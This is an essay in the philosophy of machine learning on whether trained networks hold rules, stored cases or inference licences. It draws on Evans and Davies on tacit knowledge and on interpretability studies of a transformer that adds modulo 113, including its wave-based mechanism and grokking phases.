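# Whether the generalisations learned by neural networks are rules, stored observations or inference licences

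## A trained network and three descriptions of what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on examples and repeatedly making small changes that reduce its errors. If training goes well, the network also answers correctly on examples it was not trained on, so it must have learned something more general than the examples. What it has learned is disputed. It could be a rule that the network holds and applies, or a compressed record of past cases that the network uses for new cases that resemble them. A less familiar proposal, from the philosophy of inference, is that the network is disposed to infer one thing from another without relying on a general statement.

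The dispute is easiest to follow on a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. So 55 + 71 makes 13, not 126. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained their main network on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, with their answers, and it learned to answer nearly all of the withheld pairs correctly.

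### Training

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the whole network as a set of nested functions, one for each layer, f(x) = ϑ_l(… ϑ_2(ϑ_1(x; W_1); W_2) …; W_l), where x is the input and each W is the table of weights for one layer.

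Training needs examples with the right answers and a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The addition network gives 113 scores, one for every possible sum, and its answer is the sum with the highest score. The loss is large when the right sum gets a low score. Backpropagation efficiently calculates, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w went up a little. Gradient descent then replaces w by w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this many times. Nanda and colleagues used a refinement of gradient descent for 40,000 passes through their training pairs. They also applied weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero and turns out to be important.

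Large language models learn in much the same way. Each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the text itself contains the answers. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the range of things this single gradual, error-driven method can learn supports a modest associationism, the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations. But this is a claim about the learning process, and gradual correction could produce either a compact procedure or a store of individual cases. The history of the weights is not enough on its own to determine which.

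The weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Engineers call using the trained network "inference", which is unrelated to the philosophers' sense of a step from one content to another. When in use, a language model can draw on in-weights information, which was stored during training, and on in-context information, which the prompt supplies.

### Attention and MLP layers

The addition network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. The addition network has three positions (the two numbers being added and an equals sign), and each list has 128 numbers. Every layer adds to the values in these lists. If h stands for the lists, an attention layer first produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then produces h′ + MLP(h′).

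Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the list of numbers at each position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more the second position's value contributes to the sum added at the first. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "bank", whose list of numbers shifts towards the riverbank sense when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby.

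The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the list (from 128 numbers to 512 in the addition network), applies the fixed function to each entry and shrinks the result back. Beckmann and Queloz say it combines the information that attention has brought together and adds associated information from the weights. Attention layers also recall some information, so the division of labour is not strict.

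The researchers read the addition network's answer at the position of the equals sign. Only attention can carry the two numbers to that position, and the MLP has to do much of the combining. The network's method involves waves and rotations round a circle.

### What counts as generalising

Here, a network generalises when it answers correctly on held-out cases, meaning cases absent from its training data. Its learned generalisation is whatever in the network makes those answers possible. High accuracy on the training cases is not evidence of one. Based on the sizes that Nanda and colleagues give, their main network has roughly 226,000 weights, about sixty for each training pair, which is more than enough to memorise every pair. The network seems to memorise them at first. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent while its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low, climbing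 to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

Generalising also comes in degrees. A network could memorise its training pairs and learn only that order is irrelevant. That generalisation holds for every pair, but the network would still be unable to add. If the researchers drew the 30 per cent used for training at random, it would get about three in ten held-out sums right, because the training set would contain the same numbers in reverse order, such as 55 + 71 for 71 + 55. Guessing would get fewer than one in a hundred right.

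A harder test leaves a whole class of cases out of training. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts included neither the board nor the rules. In one version, the researchers withheld every game that began with a certain opening move, a quarter of all possible lines of play. The model still produced legal moves in those games.

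### Three descriptions of one network

Take the sum 55 + 71, and suppose that the researchers held it out.

On the stored-rule description, the network contains a single mechanism that adds any two of the 113 numbers, including 55 and 71. Beckmann and Queloz favour a similar view. They think the network moves from memorised cases to the principle that unites them, and that a system with the principle no longer depends on the cases. The network need not contain anything like a written formula. Philosophers who work on tacit knowledge have tried to say what it would take to have an unwritten rule.

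On the stored-observation description, the network keeps traces of its 3,830 training pairs and answers a new pair from similar ones, much as John Stuart Mill thought that people reason from particulars to particulars. A plain lookup table could not answer 55 and 71, which is not among the training pairs, so the network would need some way to tell which stored pairs are similar. The pair 55 and 70 shares a number with 55 and 71, but its sum is 12 rather than 13, while 54 and 72 shares neither number and has the right sum. Relying on how near the numbers are can therefore give answers that are slightly wrong. Even that nearness is missing from the input, because each number arrives as a separate symbol, and before training 55 is no closer to 54 than to 3. The description can still be true, but only if training has produced a measure of similarity on which pairs with equal sums count as close.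 It is far from obvious whether a network with that measure really differs from one that has the rule.

On the inference-licence description, the network is ready to go from 55 and 71 to 13, and from every other pair to its sum, but nothing in the network states the law that covers them all. Similarly, few people use a premise about remainders to work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Gilbert Ryle called a law understood in this way an "inference-ticket". This description implies very little about the network's mechanism. The network could be equally ready to take all 12,769 steps whether one mechanism produced them all or each had its own. Some philosophers, however, require more than readiness. They hold that a licence in the strict sense entitles its holder to take the step, which a mere habit of taking it does not.

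Testing the network's accuracy cannot decide between these descriptions. The 12,769 pairs are all the possible inputs, so a complete table of stored answers and a device that adds would give the same answer for every pair.

### Content, form and use

Part of the trouble is that people treat three questions as one: what the network's knowledge is about, what form it takes in the network, and how the network uses it.

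Duede distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the relational sense, a representation is something that stands for something else. In the functional sense, it is an internal state that helps produce behaviour. Duede argues that deep networks do represent in the relational sense, since their inputs and outputs stand for things outside them, but that there is no good general reason to match individual units and weights with individual aspects of those things. We can therefore know that a network is about sums without knowing how it represents them internally. It is sensible not to assume such a match by default, but one can sometimes be found. Nanda and colleagues found a good mathematical description, in terms of the two numbers to be added, for 433 of the 512 units in their network's MLP.

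An idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz shows how easy it is to confuse questions about content, form and use. One unit in an MLP becomes active whenever a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and a large weight connects it to a unit for being in San Francisco. The content is a particular fact, the form is the strength of a connection, and the use is to infer the city from the bridge. Someone describing the content will call this a stored fact, and someone describing the use will call it a licence to infer, but they need not disagree. It is not clearly a stored observation, because the weight may result from thousands of documents and preserve no trace of any one of them.

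The stored-rule and stored-observation descriptions are mostly about the form in which a network stores what it has learned. The licence description can be true together with either of them because it is mostly about how the network uses what it has learned.

### Looking inside

Claims about form need evidence from inside the network, and the simplest way to get it is with a linear probe. Researchers record the activity x at some layer for many inputs, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive when the input has a certain property and negative when it doesn't. If the fitted formula also works on new inputs, the activity contains easily accessible information about the property.

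The success of a linear probe depends heavily on which property it is trained to detect. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc did badly, while more flexible probes brought the error down to 1.7 per cent. Later researchers trained linear probes to detect whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these recovered nearly the whole board.

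But a successful probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. A very flexible probe may even learn to compute the property itself. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and check how much better the probe trained on the real labels performs.

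Researchers get evidence that a network uses a component by ablating it, which means disabling it to see which abilities are lost. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of five wave patterns from their network's output scores, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Ablation misleads more easily when nothing changes, because the component may be unused or another may be doing the same job.

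Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, one can run the addition network on 55 and 71, copy the activity of some units, and substitute it for those units' activity while the network runs on 20 and 30. If the answer moves from 50 towards 13, those units carry information that helps determine the answer. In this network, almost everything that reaches the output comes through the MLP, so patching the whole MLP would be bound to succeed and would reveal little. A related intervention on Othello-GPT was more informative. Researchers altered the internal record of a single disc, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

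Researchers use these methods to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task. Ideally it is necessary (the network can't do the task without it) and sufficient (it can do the task while everything else is neutralised). Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The unexplained variation makes it harder to tell whether the network has learned a rule, because the circuit could be a stored rule while the part outside it could still be memory for particular cases.

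### Unfamiliar inputs and edited items

The three descriptions lead to different expectations when the inputs are no longer limited to a closed table. A network with a stored rule should do as well far from its training data as near it, provided that the rule still applies and the network encodes the new input properly. A network that relies on stored observations should do worse as new cases become less like the stored ones. How well a network with inference licences does depends on which steps training has prepared it to take. A single network may also use different methods in different cases. In the last moves of a game, Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because rules of thumb that take less computation are enough there.

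Editing the network is another way to tell these descriptions apart. Suppose an engineer wants the addition network to give 20 as the answer to 55 + 71 without changing its other answers. If the network works from stored observations, the engineer can change the trace for that sum, and any damage should fall on the pairs most like it. If a single mechanism produces all the sums, there is no separate trace to change, so the engineer has to alter the mechanism, which affects other sums too, or add an exception. Barez and colleagues warn that, in practice, finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over it, and that common methods of making a model forget often suppress an ability that later training can restore.

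Suppose that 55 + 71 was one of the training pairs and somebody wants to delete it. A network trained from scratch without that pair would almost certainly still answer 13, just as the original network correctly answers thousands of pairs it was not trained on. A telephone number that appears once in a language model's training text is different because nothing else in the text implies it. A model trained without that number could produce it only by luck.

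## What it takes to have a rule

The addition network's answers agree with a rule, but so would the answers in a complete table of sums. Having a rule must therefore take more than giving the answers it requires. Long before transformers existed, philosophers and linguists argued about what else is needed, because speakers of a language raise the same problem. They produce and understand sentences they have never encountered, yet most of them cannot state the grammar.

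### Fitting a rule, being guided by it and reading it

Quine's *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) distinguishes rules that fit behaviour, by describing it truly, from rules that guide it, by helping to cause it. Quine imagined two different grammars of English that count exactly the same sentences as well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine also held that a rule guides only people who know it and can state it. By that standard, no grammar guides native speakers, apart from a few rules remembered from school, although both grammars fit their speech as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone.

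Ludwig Wittgenstein had drawn a related distinction in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), between acting in accord with a rule and following it. Two people who had never heard of games might happen to move chess pieces in a sequence that the rules of chess allow, and they would then accord with the rules without following them. Wittgenstein looked for the difference in training and established practice, not in a mechanism hidden inside the player. Saul Kripke later developed these remarks into a sceptical argument about whether any fact determines which rule a person follows. Quine's causal version of the distinction is easier to apply to a network, because researchers can intervene on the causes inside it.

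The most obvious kind of guidance is a rule written out in the system, which the system reads. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of expert systems such as Cyc, which work from a pre-programmed base of statements and rules. If a user asks such a program for the capital of France, it finds the entry "Paris is the capital of France" and answers from that. Budding calls this explicit knowledge. Not everything in such a program can be explicit, because some part of it has to apply an entry without looking up how to apply it, or the looking up would never end (Lewis Carroll described the same regress for logical inference). A trained network normally has no such entries, only weights.

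The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed a middle case between fitting and explicit guidance, in which native speakers implicitly have one particular grammar in mind even if a different grammar would generate all the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could support this. He argued that if one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC, it is no use asking speakers which division is right, because we do not understand the question ourselves until we have a test for the right answer. He wanted evidence from what speakers are disposed to do beyond accepting some sentences and rejecting others, and he suggested that their readiness to make certain transformations or inferences might provide it. The general view is that Chomsky answered him adequately, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not.

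Quine's request for evidence was fair, but his condition that people must be able to state the rules that guide them seems too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle compared competent speakers to a villager who walks to the church without reflection, and for whom drawing a map would be a new task. Something about the villager explains why he turns left at the town hall, whether or not he can draw the map. For trained networks, the important case is being guided by a rule without being able to state it, since merely fitting a rule is too easy and explicit rules are mostly absent. Testing for this requires a method that does not rely on anyone's ability to state the rule.

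### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such a test in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). His example is a language with ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

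One way to know this language is to have 100 separate entries, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another is to have an entry for each name, an entry for each predicate and a rule for combining them. The rule is that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property its predicate expresses. Both ways assign the same meaning to every sentence, so an examiner could not tell which one a speaker used by asking only what sentences mean.

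Evans proposed that tacitly knowing a set of entries means having a separate disposition, or standing readiness to act in certain circumstances, for each one. A speaker who tacitly knows that "a" stands for John has a single disposition that can be defined as follows. For any predicate Φ and property ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ applies to things that are ψ, then on hearing Φ combined with "a" they will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is ψ. The disposition for a predicate is defined in the same way, with the names varying instead. For this to be more than a redescription of the speaker's behaviour, each disposition must be a real state of the speaker that helps to cause the ten judgements it covers.

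The two ways of knowing the language come apart when the speaker changes.

| What happens to the speaker | With 100 separate entries | With 20 entries and a rule of combination |
|---|---|---|
| Learns one sentence containing a new name | Understands that sentence only | Understands the name with all ten predicates |
| Loses one entry | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Loses the entries for "a" and "F" | Has no such entries to lose | Loses 19 sentences, since "Fa" belongs to both groups |
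| Loses the rule of combination | Has no such rule to lose | Loses all 100 sentences |
| Learns from one sentence that "a" now stands for Harry | Changes one sentence | Changes ten sentences |

A speaker with separate entries also needs more evidence to learn the language, because they have to learn all 100 sentences. A speaker with the combining rule could learn it from ten, if each contained a new name and a new predicate and the speaker could tell which part of the meaning belonged to which word.

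Even smaller differences between theories can matter. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (Thornton 2020) compares the list of 100 with two shorter theories. One has 21 entries, including a separate rule of combination. The other has 20, and each predicate's entry includes instructions for combining that predicate with a name. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether such a "five per cent difference" can matter, and thought patterns of revision could reveal it. If speakers began to use the order "Fa" to deny that John is bald, someone with a separate rule of combination could adjust by changing that rule, and all 100 sentences would change together. Someone with the 20-entry theory would need ten changes, one for each predicate.

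### One cause for many answers

Davies made the test more exact. According to Budding, he distinguished two ways a system can have a rule without explicitly representing it. In the weak sense, a system has a rule if its inputs and outputs conform to it. Budding's example is a network that tells cats from dogs. It may conform both to a rule about ear shape and to a rule about pupil shape, because the two shapes always go together in its test pictures. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule fits the network's answers better, but not what inside the network produces them.

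Tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, requires a common cause for input-output pairs that share a pattern, such as those for all the sentences containing "a". The system must contain "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Davies called a process that meets this condition causally systematic relative to that pattern. Two further conditions support this one. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, or there would be no pattern in what they mean. The inputs that belong together must also share a physical property that causes the system to treat them alike. Davies called this property syntactic structure, though it has little to do with grammar. It is more like the shape of a key, which enables every copy to open the same lock.

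Davies saw that patterns of loss alone can mislead us about how a speaker stores meanings. As Thornton recounts, he imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need two kinds of nutrient to keep working. We can picture a row for each name and a column for each predicate, with one nutrient flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John together, just as if a single entry for "a" had been lost, although no such entry exists. The nutrients have no effect on what the cells contain, and if the speaker learns a new meaning for "Fa", the other nine cells in the row stay the same. This is why Davies gave revision more weight than loss.

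Thornton doubts that revision settles the matter either, and asks why there should not be another nutrient story for it. We could easily construct one by adding a device to the grid that rewrites the rest of a row whenever one of its cells changes. Revisions would then spread even though every sentence still had its own cell. But this may not be a counterexample, because to rewrite the other nine cells correctly, the device would have to separate what "a" contributes to "Fa" from what "F" contributes. A device that can do that seems to have much of what the entry for "a" was supposed to provide.

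Philosophers have long disputed whether any of this should be called "knowledge". Wright (1986) describes one view on which speakers have beliefs about the content of the entries, mostly without realising it, and these beliefs help to explain what they do. Evans did not go that far. He thought that tacit knowledge of a language is like a rat's "belief" that a food is poisonous, which amounts only to avoiding the food after being sick from it. A person who believes the same thing can also warn the family, poison an enemy or take tiny doses to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of a language, on Evans's view, is limited like the rat's state because it serves only speaking and understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* raises a similar doubt with a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements we can explain without supposing that the cyclist knows any physics.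 Thornton concludes that tacit knowledge is not a form of knowledge. He may be right, but whether a network contains a stored rule depends on the common cause, not on whether we call it knowledge.

### What ablation and editing should do

Suppose researchers train a network on some of Evans's 100 sentences and it interprets the rest correctly. If it has a separate mechanism for each sentence, ablating one should make it fail on only that sentence. If it has a mechanism for each word, ablating the one for "a" should make it fail on the ten sentences containing "a" but not the other 90. If it has a shared mechanism for combining words, ablating that should make it fail on all 100.

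Ablation has the same weakness as the failing nutrient, however. A component may supply something that many separately stored answers need, such as a signal that keeps activity within a workable range, and those answers will fail together without it. Editing is a stronger test. The researchers alter the network so that "Fa" means that Harry is bald, and then look at the other 99 sentences. Two proportions matter:

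G = (related sentences that change to match) / 9

S = (unrelated sentences that stay the same) / 90

S should be 1 in either case, but G should be 0 if the network has separate entries and 1 if it has a single entry for "a". If G is 1 but S is low, the edit has changed something that many kinds of sentence share, and the network might not have an entry for "a" in particular.

The results will be harder to interpret in a real network, because an edit that fails to spread might have added an exception for "Fa" and left a working entry for "a" untouched. But networks are easier to study than people in one respect. An engineer can change the weights directly and test the network without further training, so no later learning can spread the change from one stored answer to the others.

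### Representations without rules

Davies applied his test to connectionist networks, the neural networks that researchers built in the 1980s as models of the mind, and concluded that they failed. These networks typically represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no feature is common to all the patterns for "coffee", Davies argued, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all, so the network lacks tacit knowledge of any rule about coffee. A description of the network in terms of rules could be approximately true at best.

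By this verdict, a network that handles two sentences through largely overlapping processes fails the test, as does a lookup table that handles them through entirely separate ones, even though the network is plainly more systematic. If having a common cause is a matter of degree, measuring the degree, as G and S do, is more useful than asking whether a network passes.

Other philosophers accepted that networks lack rules and did not think it a defect. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* attributes the standard view to Paul Smolensky. On this view, a rule-based theory describes an idealised part of what a network does, but knowledge of the rules, even tacit knowledge, does not cause the network's behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, embodies the rules and works alongside another that does not. A trained network with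 a rule in one circuit and memorised cases outside it would fit the rogue model.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson developed the idea furthest, in "Representations without Rules" (1989) and later work. They agreed with the defenders of rules that minds, and good network models of minds, contain representations whose structure affects what happens next. But they denied that exceptionless rules govern the steps from one representation to another. In their view, these steps follow only "soft laws", which hold other things being equal and have exceptions that nobody can list in full using the vocabulary of the laws themselves.

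A network can lack exact rules about what its activity represents, even though every unit in it follows an exact formula for activity and weights. Suppose that many slightly different patterns of activity all represent the Eiffel Tower, and call two of them x₁ and x₂. The network applies the same function f to both, but f(x₁) could represent Paris and f(x₂) Rome. The network would still be following its formula exactly, but the step from the Eiffel Tower to Paris would have an exception that nothing about the Eiffel Tower explains.

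A defender of rules can reply that x₁ and x₂ probably differ in content as well. Perhaps x₂ also carries the information that the text is about a film set, and a more detailed rule would mention this. The disagreement then depends on whether the exceptions disappear as researchers describe the content in more detail, and the answer could differ between networks. In 1994, Kenneth Aizawa objected more broadly that, given any network and a description of what its states represent, one can always construct exact rules for the steps between them. But rules constructed afterwards to match every step may merely fit the network, so Evans and Davies would still ask whether a common cause corresponds to each rule.

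The addition network gets nearly every held-out sum right, which is some evidence that soft laws do not account for everything networks learn. Horgan and Tienson could accept this without much difficulty, because their main concern was human thought, in which many considerations compete. They did not have to deny that a network could learn an exact rule for a small closed task.

### Whether transformers pass Davies's test

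Budding argues that Davies's conclusion does not apply to large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Budding therefore proposes a weaker version of syntactic structure, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, and so go through similar processing, rather than that they share an identical property.

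For repeated words, the weaker condition may be unnecessary. In the standard design, a token's initial embedding is the same wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position. Budding describes embeddings as containing information about context, but attention adds that information later. The two occurrences of "coffee" therefore start with a common property of the kind Davies wanted. His objection still applies to the later layers, and to different phrases for one thing, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built".

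In those cases, a system that meets the weaker condition is not obviously using a rule. The condition relies on closeness, which comes in degrees, whereas a key either fits a lock or doesn't. A system that treats a new input as it treats the nearest familiar ones seems to fit the stored-observation description at least as well as the rule description. Budding considers the weaker condition functionally equivalent to Davies's own, but this is doubtful unless similar inputs reach a single mechanism.

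The evidence that they do comes mainly from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), which Budding analyses. They corrupted a language model's activity until the model could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They then restored the original activity piece by piece and found that MLP modules in the middle layers were important for bringing back the answer "Paris". The researchers treated such a module as a memory with keys and values, where the key is a pattern for the subject and the value carries information about it. They altered the module's weights to replace the value for the Eiffel Tower with one that led the model to answer "Rome".

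The edit usually changed the answers to paraphrases too and left most unrelated facts unchanged, so G and S were both fairly high but not perfect. After another edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that a person walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If edits reliably had such effects, the altered state would serve more than one purpose, which would make it less like the rat's aversion than Evans's account of tacit knowledge allows. Budding regards the results as compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

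Later work weakens the case. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits worked about as well elsewhere as in the places Meng's tracing method had picked out. The model may store the same fact in several layers. Alternatively, questions about the Eiffel Tower may all pass through the same stretch of the network, so an edit anywhere along it can change all their answers, even if the model keeps the original fact somewhere else. In that case, a successful edit would show where the questions share a route, but not what the model has stored there. Budding acknowledges that tracing may not reliably find the common causes, and that a single unit often takes part in several unrelated processes.

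Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment supports only a limited conclusion, because causal systematicity is relative to a pattern. The model seems to have a common cause for its answers to the many ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. But for landmarks and their cities in general, it may have only a list, with one entry for the Eiffel Tower, another for the Brandenburg Gate and so on. It could hardly have anything better, since no law gives a landmark's city from its name. To find out whether a transformer can learn a rule like Evans's rule of combination, researchers need a task in which one law determines the answers to different questions, such as addition modulo 113.

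## A network that adds with waves: modular addition

Nanda and colleagues used the weights of their addition network to work out how it adds. They concluded that it places numbers on circles and adds angles, much as an hour hand turns 90 degrees to get from ten o'clock to one o'clock.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly round a circle, with the number a at an angle of 2πa/113, where 2π is a full turn. Adding b means turning a further 2πb/113. Since 113 steps lead back to the start, the final position gives the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

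The network represents a point on a circle by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It uses several circles, which differ in how far apart they place neighbouring numbers. On the circle with frequency k, each step is a turn of w = 2πk/113, so 113 steps go round k times. For each circle, the calculation has three stages:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
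2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum. They use two identities from school trigonometry, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. The network then adds up the scores from its circles, with a coefficient α_k for each:

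score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

The second stage is the hard one because it needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and a layer that only adds weighted inputs cannot multiply them. Attention can, because it multiplies a value by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. The addition network has four attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. Nanda and colleagues found that two heads each compute products for a single frequency, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger. The MLP presumably does the multiplication for the remaining frequencies.

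The method is easy to check by hand with a smaller modulus. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. By the identities, the sum has a cosine of (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62 and a sine of (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78. These are the coordinates of the number 1. The score of each answer is cos(2π(8−c)/7):

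| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is the remainder of 8 on division by 7.

### Why one wave is not enough

In that example the best wrong answers score 0.62, well below 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, the two neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. Choosing a different frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. With k = 14, for example, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so a number eight steps away from the right answer scores 0.998.

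But waves of different frequencies come close to 1 at different wrong answers, and they all reach 1 together only at the right one. Eight steps from the right answer, the wave with k = 35 is at −0.990, which almost cancels the false peak. Sixteen steps away, these two waves are both high, at 0.994 and 0.961, but a third wave with k = 52 is well below zero.

The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones, and combined them with the same identities.

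### Evidence that the network uses the waves

Finding waves in a network proves little by itself, because a sum of enough waves can reproduce any list of 113 numbers. But this network needs strikingly few. A formula with only five fitted coefficients, one for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1,442,897 scores (113 for each pair). When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, performance on held-out pairs improved, with the loss falling from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

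They replaced the activity of the MLP's 433 well-described units with the corresponding formulas, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. They also picked out ten weighted combinations of unit activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same score. The rest of the MLP's activity seems to be mostly noise, at least as far as the answers are concerned.

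### Memorising first and adding later

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the late jump from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the mechanism earlier in its training, before it showed in the network's answers.

They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss with only the five key waves kept in the scores. It is low once the wave mechanism works, even if other parts of the network still interfere with it. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those five waves removed, so it is low as long as the network can answer those pairs from memory.

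Training went through three phases. The first, memorisation, took about 1,400 passes through the training pairs. In that phase the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high, because the network was answering its training pairs without using the waves.

Circuit formation lasted until about pass 9,400. The network's answers hardly changed in this phase, and the training loss stayed very low while the held-out loss stayed high. But the restricted loss began to fall. The excluded loss rose, which means the network increasingly relied on the waves even for pairs it had already memorised.

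The held-out loss dropped suddenly only in the clean-up phase, which ended around pass 14,000. The total size of the weights fell sharply at the same time. Nanda and colleagues argue that the wave mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once it works, weight decay removes the memorised answers.

The rise in excluded loss counts against the stored-observation description. If the network relied on traces of particular cases anywhere, we would expect it to do so on the training pairs, but it came to use the waves there too.

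Barez and colleagues describe a more general account of grokking by Vikrant Varma and others (2023), in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, while a rule needs the same amount however many pairs it covers, so weight decay favours the rule once there are enough examples. Experiments confirmed two predictions of this account. A network that has learned to generalise can return to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on close to the threshold number of examples can end up generalising only partly.

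Memorisation and the rule may not depend on two separate, competing circuits, though. According to *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), grokking in small transformers recodes a circuit that is already spread across the network during memorisation, rather than switching from one module to another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, report a compatible result for a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each unit carries waves of many frequencies during memorisation, and weight decay later prunes them until only one frequency remains in each unit. If that is typical, memorised answers and the rule can be made of the same waves in different proportions.

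At the end of its memorising stage, that network correctly answered all its training pairs and their reverses, but no others. Its design adds the two embeddings together at the start, which discards their order, so it did not have to learn that order is irrelevant. The network first memorised the most common pairs, those whose reverse was also in the training set. Accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before it recovered.

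The late jump is poor evidence of a rule, so the case for one in the addition network rests on the mechanism and the ablations. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same late jump in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in networks that learn from images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks that learn arithmetic-like tasks.

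### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks that add perfectly may use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two methods. They called the one Nanda and colleagues had described the "clock" and the new one the "pizza".

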